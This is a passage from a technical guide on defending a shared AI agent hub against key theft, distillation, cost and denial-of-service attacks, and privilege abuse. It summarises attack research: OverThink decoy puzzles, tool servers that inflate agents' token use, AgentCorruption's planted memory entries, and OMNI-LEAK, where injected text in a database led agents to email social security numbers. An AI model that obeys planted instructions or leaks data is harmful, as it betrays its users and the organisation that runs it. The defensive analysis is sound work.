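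Even a generous limit would greatly reduce some thefts. Shivam (2026), writing about a report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes attackers making nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. If they used one key, the bucket in the example would have let through 180 requests.

### Counting text and cost instead of requests

Requests to a language model vary enormously in size. Sixty requests of 50 tokens each total 3,000 tokens, while 60 requests that each include a 500,000-token archive total 30 million. A limit based only on the number of requests counts both the same, so a gateway should also limit tokens or, preferably, spending, since prices differ between models and output usually costs more than input.

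The bucket still works if its permits stand for money. Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (invented prices). A request with x input tokens and y output tokens then costs

(2x + 10y) / 1,000,000 dollars

The gateway can't know a request's full cost until the model stops writing. If it waits until then to charge the caller, a thief with $1 left on a stolen key can start 100 requests at once. Each one passes the budget check because the gateway hasn't yet charged for the others.

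The usual solution is to reserve the maximum cost before forwarding the request. The gateway caps the answer at m output tokens, deducts the cost of x input and m output tokens, and refunds the unused part afterwards. With 10,000 input tokens and a cap of 4,000 output tokens, it reserves 6 cents. If the model writes only 500 tokens, the request costs 2.5 cents and the caller gets 3.5 cents back. With $1 left, the thief can start only 16 such requests at once.

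Reserving the cost of the longest allowed answer also limits how many requests an honest user can run at once. If answers usually run to 500 tokens, a dollar would pay for 40 of them, but the reservation allows fewer. Lowering the limit on answer length lets more requests run together but cuts off long answers. Some operators may prefer to reserve a typical amount and accept a small overspend, which is sensible for a trusted team with a monthly budget but less so for a key that dozens of contractors share.

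If each agent in a hub has its own quota, a planner whose request passes to several agents can in effect use all of their quotas. The hub should therefore attach the planner's identity to the job, and the gateway should count every call in that job against the planner's quota.

### One count for several gateways

Large organisations run several copies of the gateway so that the service continues if one fails. If the distributor has three copies and each keeps its own bucket, a caller who spreads requests across them can make 360 requests in the first minute instead of 120.

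The exact solution is a shared counter in a fast database that all three copies consult. Each copy must check the number of permits left and subtract from it in a single step. Otherwise two copies can both read that one permit is left and both let a request through. The shared counter adds a short delay to every request. If the database goes down, the gateways must either refuse everyone or stop checking limits, which an attacker might be able to cause deliberately.

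Alternatively, each copy can enforce a third of the limit independently. This needs no database, but a caller whose requests all happen to reach one copy gets only a third of the allowance. As a compromise, each copy can withdraw permits from the shared counter in batches of, say, ten. The total stays correct, most requests avoid the delay, and at worst a few permits sit unused at a copy with little traffic. The distributor could use batches normally and fall back on fixed thirds when the database is down, so that a failure on a storm night would slow the outage team's requests without blocking them.

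### Copying a model through valid accounts

Some paying callers misuse an API for distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Distillation is a standard method that AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it becomes misuse when a competitor does it covertly and against the provider's terms. The answers are then worth more to the competitor than the price of the tokens.

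Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of making more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

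In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the daily peak |
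| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and argues for restrictions on selling them chips. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make similar accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese companies' copying of models from several American developers. The advisory makes the general account more credible but does not confirm Anthropic's counts.

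A gateway can't recognise this kind of misuse from one request. Anthropic's February report gives a typical prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many honest customers write the same thing, so the prompt becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

### Callers with thousands of accounts

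Rate limits apply to accounts, and a caller who opens N accounts gets N times the limit:

N(B + rt)

Anthropic found a single proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If each account had the bucket from the earlier example, 20,000 accounts could make 2.4 million requests in a minute.

The example bucket would allow each account more than 86,000 requests a day, far more than the campaigns Anthropic describes needed. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day was spread across more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. The Moonshot operation sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. A per-account limit low enough to stop that would be too low for a working programmer.

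Callers can also disguise themselves. The proxy services that Anthropic describes use false names and stolen payment cards, and Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses and connections that appeared to come from private homes. The network of 20,000 accounts mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Key thieves do this on a smaller scale. The operator that hrbrmstr observed gave between 43 and 473 false program names per run, many of them belonging to well-known AI companies' web crawlers, so a limit based on the name would not detect that the requests came from one busy visitor. The crawler disguise is easy to defeat because the companies publish ways to check whether a crawler is theirs.

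Defenders have several replies, and a little arithmetic helps to compare them. Suppose an attacker wants Q requests a day, each account can make L requests a day, and an account survives D days before the provider bans it. The attacker then needs

Q / (L × D)

new accounts every day. If Q is 3 million, L is 860 and accounts last a month, the attacker needs about 116 new accounts a day, which is no great obstacle for a business that makes them in bulk. If every account lasted only two hours, the figure would be about 42,000. With bans that fast, the rate limit matters again. An attacker who expects to lose each account in two hours will use it as hard as possible, and at one request per second each account yields about 7,260 requests before the ban, so 413 new accounts a day would be enough. Rate limits do little against many accounts on their own, but they cap how much each account can take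 before someone catches it.

Catching abusive accounts quickly depends on linking them to each other. In February, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The American agencies recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for individual subscriptions with the traffic of a large company. They also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since the copiers spread their requests across many services. Banning linked accounts one group at a time may not be enough. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts and act against all of them together.

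Identity checks make each new account harder to open. Anthropic requires some users to prove who they are when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. Identity checks work less well against stolen accounts, which belong to real companies that would pass them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's newest measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the underlying measure, the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted. These are the notes a model writes before its answer, and copiers value them highly. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how many accounts have gone, and it can't include copiers Anthropic hasn't detected.

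Many of the measures behind this result also go beyond guarding the entrance. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes restrictions on who can reuse a model's reasoning, classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. In Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, but much of the model's ability can still be copied.

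These safeguards also affect honest users. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes per million honest requests. Since late September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by sufficiently accurate classifiers, so a user whose request is blocked by mistake pays without getting an answer. Some developers have had to rewrite their software. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning copiers away. A provider that does nothing keeps that revenue, and copiers can move to it. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu abandoned an attempt to copy Anthropic's best public model and switched to an older Anthropic model and a competitor's model because their safeguards were weaker.

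The American agencies recommend making the answers to suspected copiers subtly worse, which seems especially hard on innocent users. An innocent user can complain about being blocked by the gateway but may never discover that an answer is slightly wrong, and at the distributor that answer might be about transformers.

The objection about many accounts is much weaker for a private hub, because the distributor knows its 40 teams and strangers can't open accounts. Its administrators mainly have to tie each quota to a team or a person rather than a key. Otherwise, an employee who creates ten virtual keys gets ten allowances. If a team shares one quota, a colleague's runaway script can use up everybody's share for the day. Giving each person a smaller limit within the team's limit reduces this problem.

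A model provider, however, sees the distributor's hub as one customer with the traffic of 40. If a thief sells access to the billing team's key through a transfer station, the provider may see signs of copying and suspend the whole company's account. Limits per organisation would then lock out the outage team too. The distributor can lower this risk by making virtual keys short-lived and usable only from its own network. These restrictions don't stop the contractor who copied the billing key from a script, works inside the building and stays within the billing team's normal usage. The gateway cannot reliably tell this person from the billing team, and the damage depends on what the key permits.

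## Keeping the hub running under floods and expensive requests

The contractor could also use the billing team's key to slow the hub down for everyone without exceeding the team's rate limit, because a request of a few dozen words can start hours of model runs and tool calls. A guarded gateway can still keep the hub available if it keeps metering each job after admitting it and rejects some legitimate work when too much arrives at once.

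Several different problems can make a hub unavailable:

- A network flood fills the hub's internet connection with junk traffic. The gateway can't stop it, because the damage happens before the gateway reads anything. The usual remedy is to put a filtering service with a much larger connection in front of the hub, or to keep the hub off the public internet.
- A costly request looks ordinary but makes a model or tool do far more work than its length suggests.
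- In a runaway loop, agents keep calling tools or each other because nothing ends the job.
- In a retry storm, callers resend requests that a slow hub hasn't answered, which slows it further.
- Budget exhaustion leaves every machine running but uses up the money. Once a team reaches its spending cap, the gateway refuses its requests, so that team has an outage all the same.

### Why a busy hub slows down suddenly

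Suppose an inference server can handle μ requests per second on average and receives λ. If requests arrive at random, take a random time to serve and go through one at a time, the mean time in seconds from arrival to answer is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

If a server can process 10 requests per second (μ = 10), a request takes 0.2 seconds on average when 5 arrive per second (λ = 5), 1 second at λ = 9 and 10 seconds at λ = 9.9. If λ reaches 10, the queue grows without limit. Real inference servers process many requests together, so their exact delays differ, but delays still rise steeply near full capacity.

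An attacker can bring a server to that point without sending many requests. For requests of any mix of lengths, still served one at a time, queueing theory gives

T = E[S] + λE[S²] / (2(1 − λE[S]))

where S is the time needed to serve one request and E means the average. Because the formula squares S, a few very long requests lengthen the wait for everybody.

At λ = 9, the server's mean time is 1 second. If one request in 1,000 takes 40 times as long to serve as the others, the server gets about 32 slow requests an hour and the mean time rises to 3.7 seconds. At 65 slow requests an hour, the mean time is nearly 13 seconds, and at 97 the server can't keep up. A caller limited to 60 requests a minute could send 97 in two minutes.

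### Requests built to be expensive

Researchers knew about such inputs before chatbots became common. In a paper released in 2020 and published in 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that they work because inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the increase was roughly 30-fold for language models whose internals the attackers could inspect, and one input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

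Reasoning models are easier to slow down, because the length of their reasoning depends on what they read. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy puzzles in documents that a model would read while answering a user's question. The model worked through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answered the question, usually about as accurately as before, so the user had no reason to complain. Across nine models and three sets of questions, the largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, when OpenAI's o1 went from about 160 per question to 7,440 on a reading-comprehension test and still got every answer right. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 used about 1.4 times as many tokens on one task.

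Newer models don't seem to be more resistant. GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack GPT-5 used about 3,600 and o3-mini about 2,200. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used more than twice as many under attack as Claude 3.7. Three prompt-injection filters flagged none of the decoys, presumably because puzzles don't break any rules. Kumar and colleagues had another model strip irrelevant material from the documents, which removed the decoys they had tailored to each document but also halved the accuracy of the answers.

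The gateway's identity checks don't help here, because the request comes from an honest planner and the decoy could be in a supplier's manual.

Token use rises much further when the attacker controls a tool server. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text that a tool server showed to an agent, which made the agent send a long series of wordy calls before it received the correct result. They tested six models on 464 queries. Mistral Large generated an average of 57,255 tokens per query on one set, up from 87, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase for any model was about 65-fold. Between 76 and 96% of the attacked queries ran long and still ended in a correct answer, and the monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

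For a shared hub, the effect on other users matters more. Zhou and colleagues ran a harmless workload on the same machine during the attack, and the workload's speed fell by about half on average. In one case it dropped from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens per second. A compromised tool server could therefore slow down teams that never use it. The experiment used a simulated agent with prepared tool replies and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effects may be quite different on a production hub.

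Tool output also keeps costing money after it arrives. The hub usually sends earlier results back to the model with each new call, and the provider charges for them again. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens, then N model calls read a total of

NP + N(N − 1)T / 2

input tokens. With P = 1,000 and T = 5,000, a job of 20 calls reads 970,000 tokens and a job of 40 calls reads 3.94 million. Doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples its cost.

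Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, tested attacks that exploit this by padding a tool's replies and prompting the agent to continue. Of 69 attack sessions on priced models, 51 cost more than 10 cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine sessions without an attack cost 2.5 cents. If each of the distributor's 200 agents ran 50 sessions a day at $3.40 each, the company would pay $34,000 a day.

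Zhang and colleagues also report a 14,293-fold increase, but this compares all the input in a session with the input of its first call, so a short first call inflates it. In another test, where attack and honest sessions both lasted four turns, the simplest attack raised the cost by only 25 to 31%. Most of the damage in the long sessions therefore seems to come from keeping the agent running for more turns.

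### Jobs that never end

An agent can also fail to stop because of an ordinary programming mistake. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat model or tool calls without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. That is less than 1% of the projects, but the search tool missed at least seven more loops and could find only flaws visible in code.

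In 17 of the loops, the program retried after errors without a limit. In 16, it continued as long as the model called another tool, and in 14, a group of agents could exchange messages indefinitely. One loop was in a virtual assistant that Nvidia publishes for developers to build on. Whenever the model returned an empty answer, the program added a reminder to the conversation and queried the model again, without a limit. Each reminder made the conversation longer, so each attempt cost slightly more than the last.

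Popular agent frameworks offer turn limits, but a developer can put the limit on the wrong loop. Suppose the distributor's work-order agent can take at most ten turns per attempt, and a checking agent sends every rejected draft back for another attempt. Each attempt stays within the limit, but the job can run forever because nothing limits the number of attempts.

Delegation can multiply the work that one request creates. If every agent may hand tasks to three others, three levels of delegation can involve 40 agents, including the orchestrator, and six levels can involve 1,093. The hub should therefore limit both the depth of delegation and the total number of agents per job. It has to keep these counts itself and pass them along with the job, or an agent could reset them by submitting its subtask as a new request.

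### How retries keep a hub down

A short burst of traffic can cause an outage that lasts long after the burst ends, which engineers call a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates one on a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Callers that get no answer within nine seconds resend the request, up to three times. Arrivals jumped to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5, but the queue was still full ten minutes later.

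Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one takes about ten seconds to reach the front of the queue. Its sender gives up after nine seconds and sends it again, but the server still processes the abandoned request. Each original request can turn into four, so 9.5 requests a second can become 38. Without retries, a queue of 100 would shrink by an average of 0.5 requests a second and clear in a little over three minutes. The simulated server did recover quickly when Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals to 8 a second.

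Such failures are rare but serious. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 of them at 11 organisations, including Amazon and Google, which found that retries helped sustain more than half. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) sets out the usual classification, in which the trigger and the effect that prolongs the failure can each either add work or reduce capacity. For example, a crashed inference server reduces capacity, and the retries that follow add work. An attacker who understands this can send a few minutes of traffic and then stop, because retries from the hub's own users can keep it down.

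Hubs are prone to retry storms because they have many layers. If an agent, the orchestrator and the gateway each try a failed call up to four times, one request can reach the model provider 64 times. It is better to let only one layer retry, with random and increasing delays, and to cap retries as a share of new requests. The cap must fit within the spare capacity. At 9.5 requests a second, the server described above has room for only about 5% more.

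### Rejecting work early

When a hub has more work than it can finish, it is often best to refuse some requests immediately, which engineers call load shedding. The gateway can estimate the wait by dividing the number of queued requests by the number the server handles per second. With 60 requests waiting and 10 served each second, the wait is about six seconds. If the caller will wait only five seconds, the gateway should refuse the request and tell the caller when to try again.

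Capping the queue also protects against retry storms. In the model of Alvaro and colleagues, the expected recovery time rises sharply once the queue can hold about 75 requests. A cap of 50 would keep most waits near five seconds, well inside the nine-second limit. Refused callers may retry, but refusing a request takes almost no computation if the gateway does so before the request reaches a model.

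Every job should also carry a deadline. Before starting a step, each part of the hub checks how much time is left, and when the deadline passes, the hub cancels the job's agents, tool calls and model runs. If only the gateway times out, the agents behind it will keep working on a job nobody is waiting for.

Rejecting requests early keeps the hub responsive, but it can also block urgent ones. If a runaway job fills the queue, the next request rejected might come from the team responding to an outage.

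### Reserving capacity for stop commands and alarms

The distributor can sort requests into priority classes and reserve capacity for the most urgent, such as commands to stop an agent and alarms about dangerous equipment. For example, it might reserve a tenth of the server, enough to handle one request a second. If alarms arrive every ten seconds on average, each alarm takes about 1 / (1 − 0.1) = 1.1 seconds, however long the ordinary queue is.

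The gateway must assign each request's priority class based on the caller's identity, because anybody can write "urgent" in a request. Reserved capacity costs money even when nobody uses it, so the hub can lend it to overnight reports and other work that it can cancel immediately, but not to jobs that have to finish.

A stop command shouldn't depend on a model. A small separate program that can cancel jobs and suspend credentials will keep working when every inference server is busy. It needs its own network connection and its own way of checking who sent the command, or the flood it is meant to end could block it.

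### Sharing a server fairly

Within a class, the hub has to divide capacity between teams. Taking one request from each team in turn can divide it unfairly, because a team whose requests need 20,000 tokens gets 40 times as much capacity as one whose requests need 500.

The Virtual Token Counter, which Ying Sheng and colleagues published in 2024, shares out the work itself. The scheduler does the following:

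1. It keeps a counter for each team and adds to it as the server reads and writes that team's tokens. Output tokens usually count for more because they take longer to produce.
2. When there is room for another request, it picks one from the waiting team with the lowest counter.
3. When a team returns after a quiet period, it raises that team's counter to at least the lowest counter among the teams already waiting.

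The last step prevents a team that was idle all week from using its low counter to take over the server on Friday. The scheduler updates a team's counter as the model writes each token, so it doesn't need to predict how long an answer will be. A team can use the whole server when nobody else is waiting, so no capacity is left idle.

If all 40 teams have work waiting, each gets about a fortieth of the server, and a runaway job in billing uses up only billing's share. An equal share would be far too little for the outage team on a storm night, so an administrator should be able to give that team a larger weight. As with quotas, the counters have to track usage by team or person rather than by key.

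### Task budgets and circuit breakers

Fair scheduling limits how fast a job can use the server but not how long it runs, so the hub also needs a budget for each job. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a gateway that gives each subtask a one-time token allowance, based on what honest tasks of the same kind have used. Before every model call, the gateway reserves the maximum number of tokens the call could use. Restarting a subtask doesn't renew its allowance. A subtask that runs out may draw on a recovery pool, which is shared across the whole job and is never refilled.

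If a job may use H tokens in all and a fraction ρ goes into a pool for recovering from failures, ordinary work gets (1 − ρ)H and recovery gets ρH. With H = 300,000 and ρ = 0.2, that is 240,000 tokens for ordinary work and 60,000 for recovery. The job can't use more than 300,000 tokens, however often its subtasks fail.

Chen and colleagues compared this with an agent that had only a step limit and a deadline. With the largest tool outputs, the budgets cut token use per task by 77%, from about 913,000 to 211,000. When the attacker's text stayed in the conversation, the budgets saved 22.5%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 57% to 43%. Against repeated errors they saved only 5%, but the experiment injected at most four errors per task, so it is a weak test of runaway loops. On honest tasks with the same model, the budgets did not change the overall success rate.

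The size of the budget matters. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls limited the resources their attack used but often didn't stop it, because the attack adapted to use whatever the cap allowed. If an ordinary job needs 5,000 tokens and the cap is 100,000, an attacker can still make the job use 20 times as many tokens as it needs.

A hub can also enforce limits before it sends tool output back to the model. Zhang and colleagues propose limits on prompt size, prompt growth since the last call, repeated tool calls and total spending. These limits stopped all 41 attacks in a replay of recorded sessions. However, recorded attacks can't adapt, and Baek and colleagues note a general shortage of tests in which the attacker responds to the defence.

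Replacing old tool results with short summaries also saves money. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, resending everything cost 21 to 36% more than summarising or deleting old results on tasks that didn't need them. On tasks that did, agents completed 10 or 11 out of 12 with summaries, depending on the provider, compared with 2 out of 12 when the hub deleted the old results.

Hub operators can't rely on tool servers to set these limits. In a random sample of 95 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software, Zhang and colleagues found at least one such safeguard in only 17, and just one of those limited cost.

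The distributor could keep an emergency allowance that only a named manager can release, in case an attacker uses up the outage team's budget. The attacker could then spend the allowance too, but only after a person has reviewed the bill.

A circuit breaker temporarily stops the hub from calling a tool or model that has been failing. For example, if half of the last 20 calls to the asset database fail, the hub stops calling it for 30 seconds, and agents get an immediate error instead of waiting and retrying. The hub then sends one test call and resumes normal traffic if it succeeds. This gives the database time to recover, but an attacker who can make calls fail on purpose could trip the breaker for everyone. The hub should therefore not count errors caused by a caller's bad input, and if all the failures come from one team, it should block that team's calls first.

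### Shuffle sharding

Some requests crash or block whatever handles them. To contain the damage, the distributor could split its workers (the processes that run jobs) between teams. With 8 workers in four fixed pairs, a bad request can take down only the pair assigned to the team that sent it. But any other team has a 1 in 4 chance of sharing that pair.

Shuffle sharding assigns each team a random pair of workers. With 8 workers there are (8 × 7) / 2 = 28 possible pairs, so the probability that another team has the same pair is 1/28. Of the 39 other teams, an average of 1.4 would lose both workers, compared with nearly 10 under fixed pairs. Protection improves quickly with more workers and larger groups, because 16 workers in groups of three allow 560 combinations.

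The drawback is that more teams lose one worker. In 12 of the 28 cases (43%), a team shares exactly one worker with the attacker and is left with half its usual capacity. The team's service stays up only if the hub detects the failure and sends all the team's requests to the remaining worker. The hub must also not move the attacker's job to a new pair after the crash, or the job could take down all 8 workers in turn.

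Each team can also use only a quarter of the machines, which is a serious drawback for the outage team in a storm. And the separation doesn't protect anything that all the workers share. If they all use the same database or model provider account, one team can still exhaust it for the rest.

### What to do when a check fails

The hub's safeguards can fail under load. If the service that checks logins stops responding, the gateway can either refuse every request (failing closed) or let requests through unchecked (failing open). Failing open lets an attacker get in by overloading the login check. But if every check fails closed, an attacker can shut down the hub by overloading any one of them.

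The right choice depends on the action. Let p be the chance that a request is hostile, A the harm from allowing a hostile request and R the harm from refusing an honest one. Allowing requests does less harm on average when

pA < (1 − p)R

Suppose that refusing a legitimate request costs $500 and allowing a hostile transformer lookup costs $1,000. The hub should then allow lookups unless more than a third of them are hostile. If approving a hostile work order costs $100,000, the hub should refuse approvals once about 0.5% of them are hostile. The operator shouldn't estimate the hostile share from an ordinary day's traffic, because an attacker may have caused the failure to send hostile requests.

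The distributor might settle on these rules:

| What has failed | What the hub does in the meantime |
|---|---|
| Login service | Accepts signed credentials issued in the past hour, which the gateway can verify on its own, and refuses everyone else |
| Spending counter | Applies fixed, lower limits at each gateway |
| Human approval | Holds the action, asks a second person, and rejects it if nobody answers |
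| Prompt-injection filter | Lets agents look things up in internal databases but blocks outside documents, outgoing messages and changes |
| Activity log | Saves entries locally, and blocks changes when the space runs out |

A weakness of the login rule is that someone could keep their access for up to an hour after the company withdraws it. For approvals, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) also recommends rejecting requests that time out. It warns that if a system approves them automatically, an attacker can get a dangerous one approved by submitting it on a Friday evening or by overloading the reviewers with harmless ones. The paper's list of threats comes from AI-assisted analysis with expert review, not from attack experiments, but the reasoning is sound. A hub with 200 agents can easily produce more requests than anyone will read.

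Stop commands need the opposite default, because stopping an agent by mistake usually does less harm than failing to stop it. They still need a signature, or anyone could shut down the outage team's agents during a storm. The company can test this by switching off the login service on a quiet afternoon and trying to stop an agent.

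## Limiting what the hub may do on others' behalf

Identity checks and quotas control who may give the hub work, and how much. They don't stop the hub from doing work it shouldn't, for example when a known caller asks for something that only the hub is allowed to do, or when the orchestrator follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice. People who want to limit the hub's authority assume that such failures will continue, so they want software outside the model to control what each agent may do. A compromised orchestrator could then propose a harmful action but couldn't carry it out.

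### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in the directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

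Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy". It had permissions from both the company and the user, but could not specify which it was using when it opened a file.

The distributor's clerk who gets the work-order agent to approve an order exploits the same weakness. The tool server receives a request from an agent that is allowed to approve orders, and the request doesn't identify the clerk. In a prompt injection, whoever planted the text uses the agent in the same way, with even less right to do so.

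### Roles that cover every agent

Programs in the cloud run under a role, a named set of permissions, and whoever controls a program can use all of its role's permissions. In April 2026 Unit 42 published a study of the starter toolkit for Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. The toolkit automatically creates a role when a developer launches an agent, and that role's permissions covered every agent in the customer's account. An attacker who took over one agent could download another agent's software, find the identifier for that agent's memory in it, and then read or alter the memory.

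The role also let any agent use any code interpreter, a service that runs programs for agents. Interpreters have their own roles, so an agent with few permissions could run commands with a more powerful interpreter's permissions, much as Hardy's user did with the compiler.

In Zenity's demonstration against AgentCore, which the company named AgentCorruption, each agent ran in its own small virtual machine, but temporary credentials for its role were available inside that machine and also worked outside Amazon's platform. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers used an ordinary chat to ask a test agent to fetch these credentials and send them to an outside server, which it did. The default role gave the researchers access to other agents' code and stored keys, as well as the private conversations. They also planted entries in other agents' long-term memory that made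 those agents fetch new instructions from the researchers before every answer. These entries remain after the stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours.

Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson described the results as "expected and documented behavior". The documentation partly supports this. After Unit 42's report, Amazon added a warning that the toolkit's roles are for development and testing, and it told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". But default roles end up in production for the same reason that example keys end up on public gateways. Zenity reported the broad role in January 2026 and found it unchanged in June. By 29 September, Amazon had removed the rights to call other agents, read private conversations and fetch stored secrets, which suggests that most agents had never needed them.

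KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that in December Amazon previewed separate identities for individual agents and a way to check their actions against rules. These should make it easier to give each agent a narrow role, though someone still has to decide what each role allows.

Narrow roles may not be enough if an attacker can combine their permissions to gain wider access. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports a test in which the security company Skyhawk used a low-privilege role to gain control of a customer's whole AWS organisation. Skyhawk says the customer had already trimmed its permissions and that every permission used was valid and intentional. The claim is hard to assess because Skyhawk sells the tool that did this and didn't name the customer. But it is plausible, since an administrator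 who reviews permissions one at a time won't notice what two of them allow together.

### Flaws in gateways and workflow engines

Software flaws can also turn a small permission into a large one, as with the LiteLLM flaw that let any logged-in user run commands on the gateway. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes similar flaws in the development kit for AgentCore, an agent platform. They could have let attackers reach the customer's AWS credentials and run commands in the sandboxes where agents execute code.

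Workflow engines are especially exposed because they run small pieces of user-written code. n8n, an engine used by more than 230,000 organisations, lets workflow authors write short expressions, for example to insert a customer's name into a message. It evaluates these expressions as program code inside a sandbox that is supposed to block dangerous operations. The engine runs in the same process as the credential store, so anyone who escapes the sandbox can get every key the company has saved.

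In *Weird Machine Compositors*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe how they repeatedly escaped n8n's restrictions. They reported a first method on 21 December 2025, and n8n released a fix within 48 hours. They found a second on 24 December. n8n shipped nine more fixes in January, but on 7 February Cohen and Fogel reported a method that avoided all nine. These escapes required an account that could edit workflows, but a related flaw required no account, because n8n could evaluate a visitor's answer on a public form as if the workflow's author had written it.

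Cohen and Fogel argue that no amount of patching can make this kind of sandbox safe. It works by listing what to block, and the programming language has far more features than the list covers. The language's specification defines 72 kinds of syntax element, n8n's code handled 25 of them, and new versions of the language add more. A few escapes from one product don't prove such a general claim, but Java's built-in sandbox and vm2, a popular one for JavaScript, went through the same cycle of escapes and repairs before their developers gave up on them. (vm2 has since returned, and researchers have broken it again.)

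Cohen and Fogel recommend listing the few operations that expressions may use and refusing everything else. Moving the credential store into a separate process would also help, because an escape wouldn't immediately expose the keys.

### An injection passed on by a subordinate agent

An attacker can also use the hub's permissions through a less privileged agent, without exploiting a software flaw. In the OMNI-LEAK experiment, Naik and colleagues gave their hub a seemingly strong safeguard. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers, and the database agent could read the private table only when the user talking to the orchestrator had permission. An attacker without that permission couldn't get the numbers by asking for them, however the request was worded.

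The attacker therefore planted text in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an innocent question, such as which department an employee worked in. The database agent read the planted text while it had that user's access, fetched the numbers and got the orchestrator to send them out through the email agent.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten such texts, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knew the database's layout and one for an attacker who didn't. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five innocent questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address.

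| Model used for every agent | Runs per successful attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in one configuration, no success in the other five |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no success |

The ranges cover the two versions and three database sizes. Hiding the layout made the attack only somewhat harder, and database size made little difference.

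A strong orchestrator gave little protection when the agents under it were weak. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 runs. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction, so the version that reached the orchestrator no longer looked suspicious. A company that pays for the best model only for its orchestrator may get much less security than it expects.

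Claude Sonnet 4 was also vulnerable. In a variant without the email agent, where the planted text asked for the private data to be copied into the public table, it complied about once in 78 to 500 runs. Naik and colleagues note that even one success in 500 could leak a 100-person company's data within five days. That assumes each employee asks one question a day and every question encounters the planted text, which is pessimistic, but attackers can plant text in more than one place.

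### Working out what an agent may do

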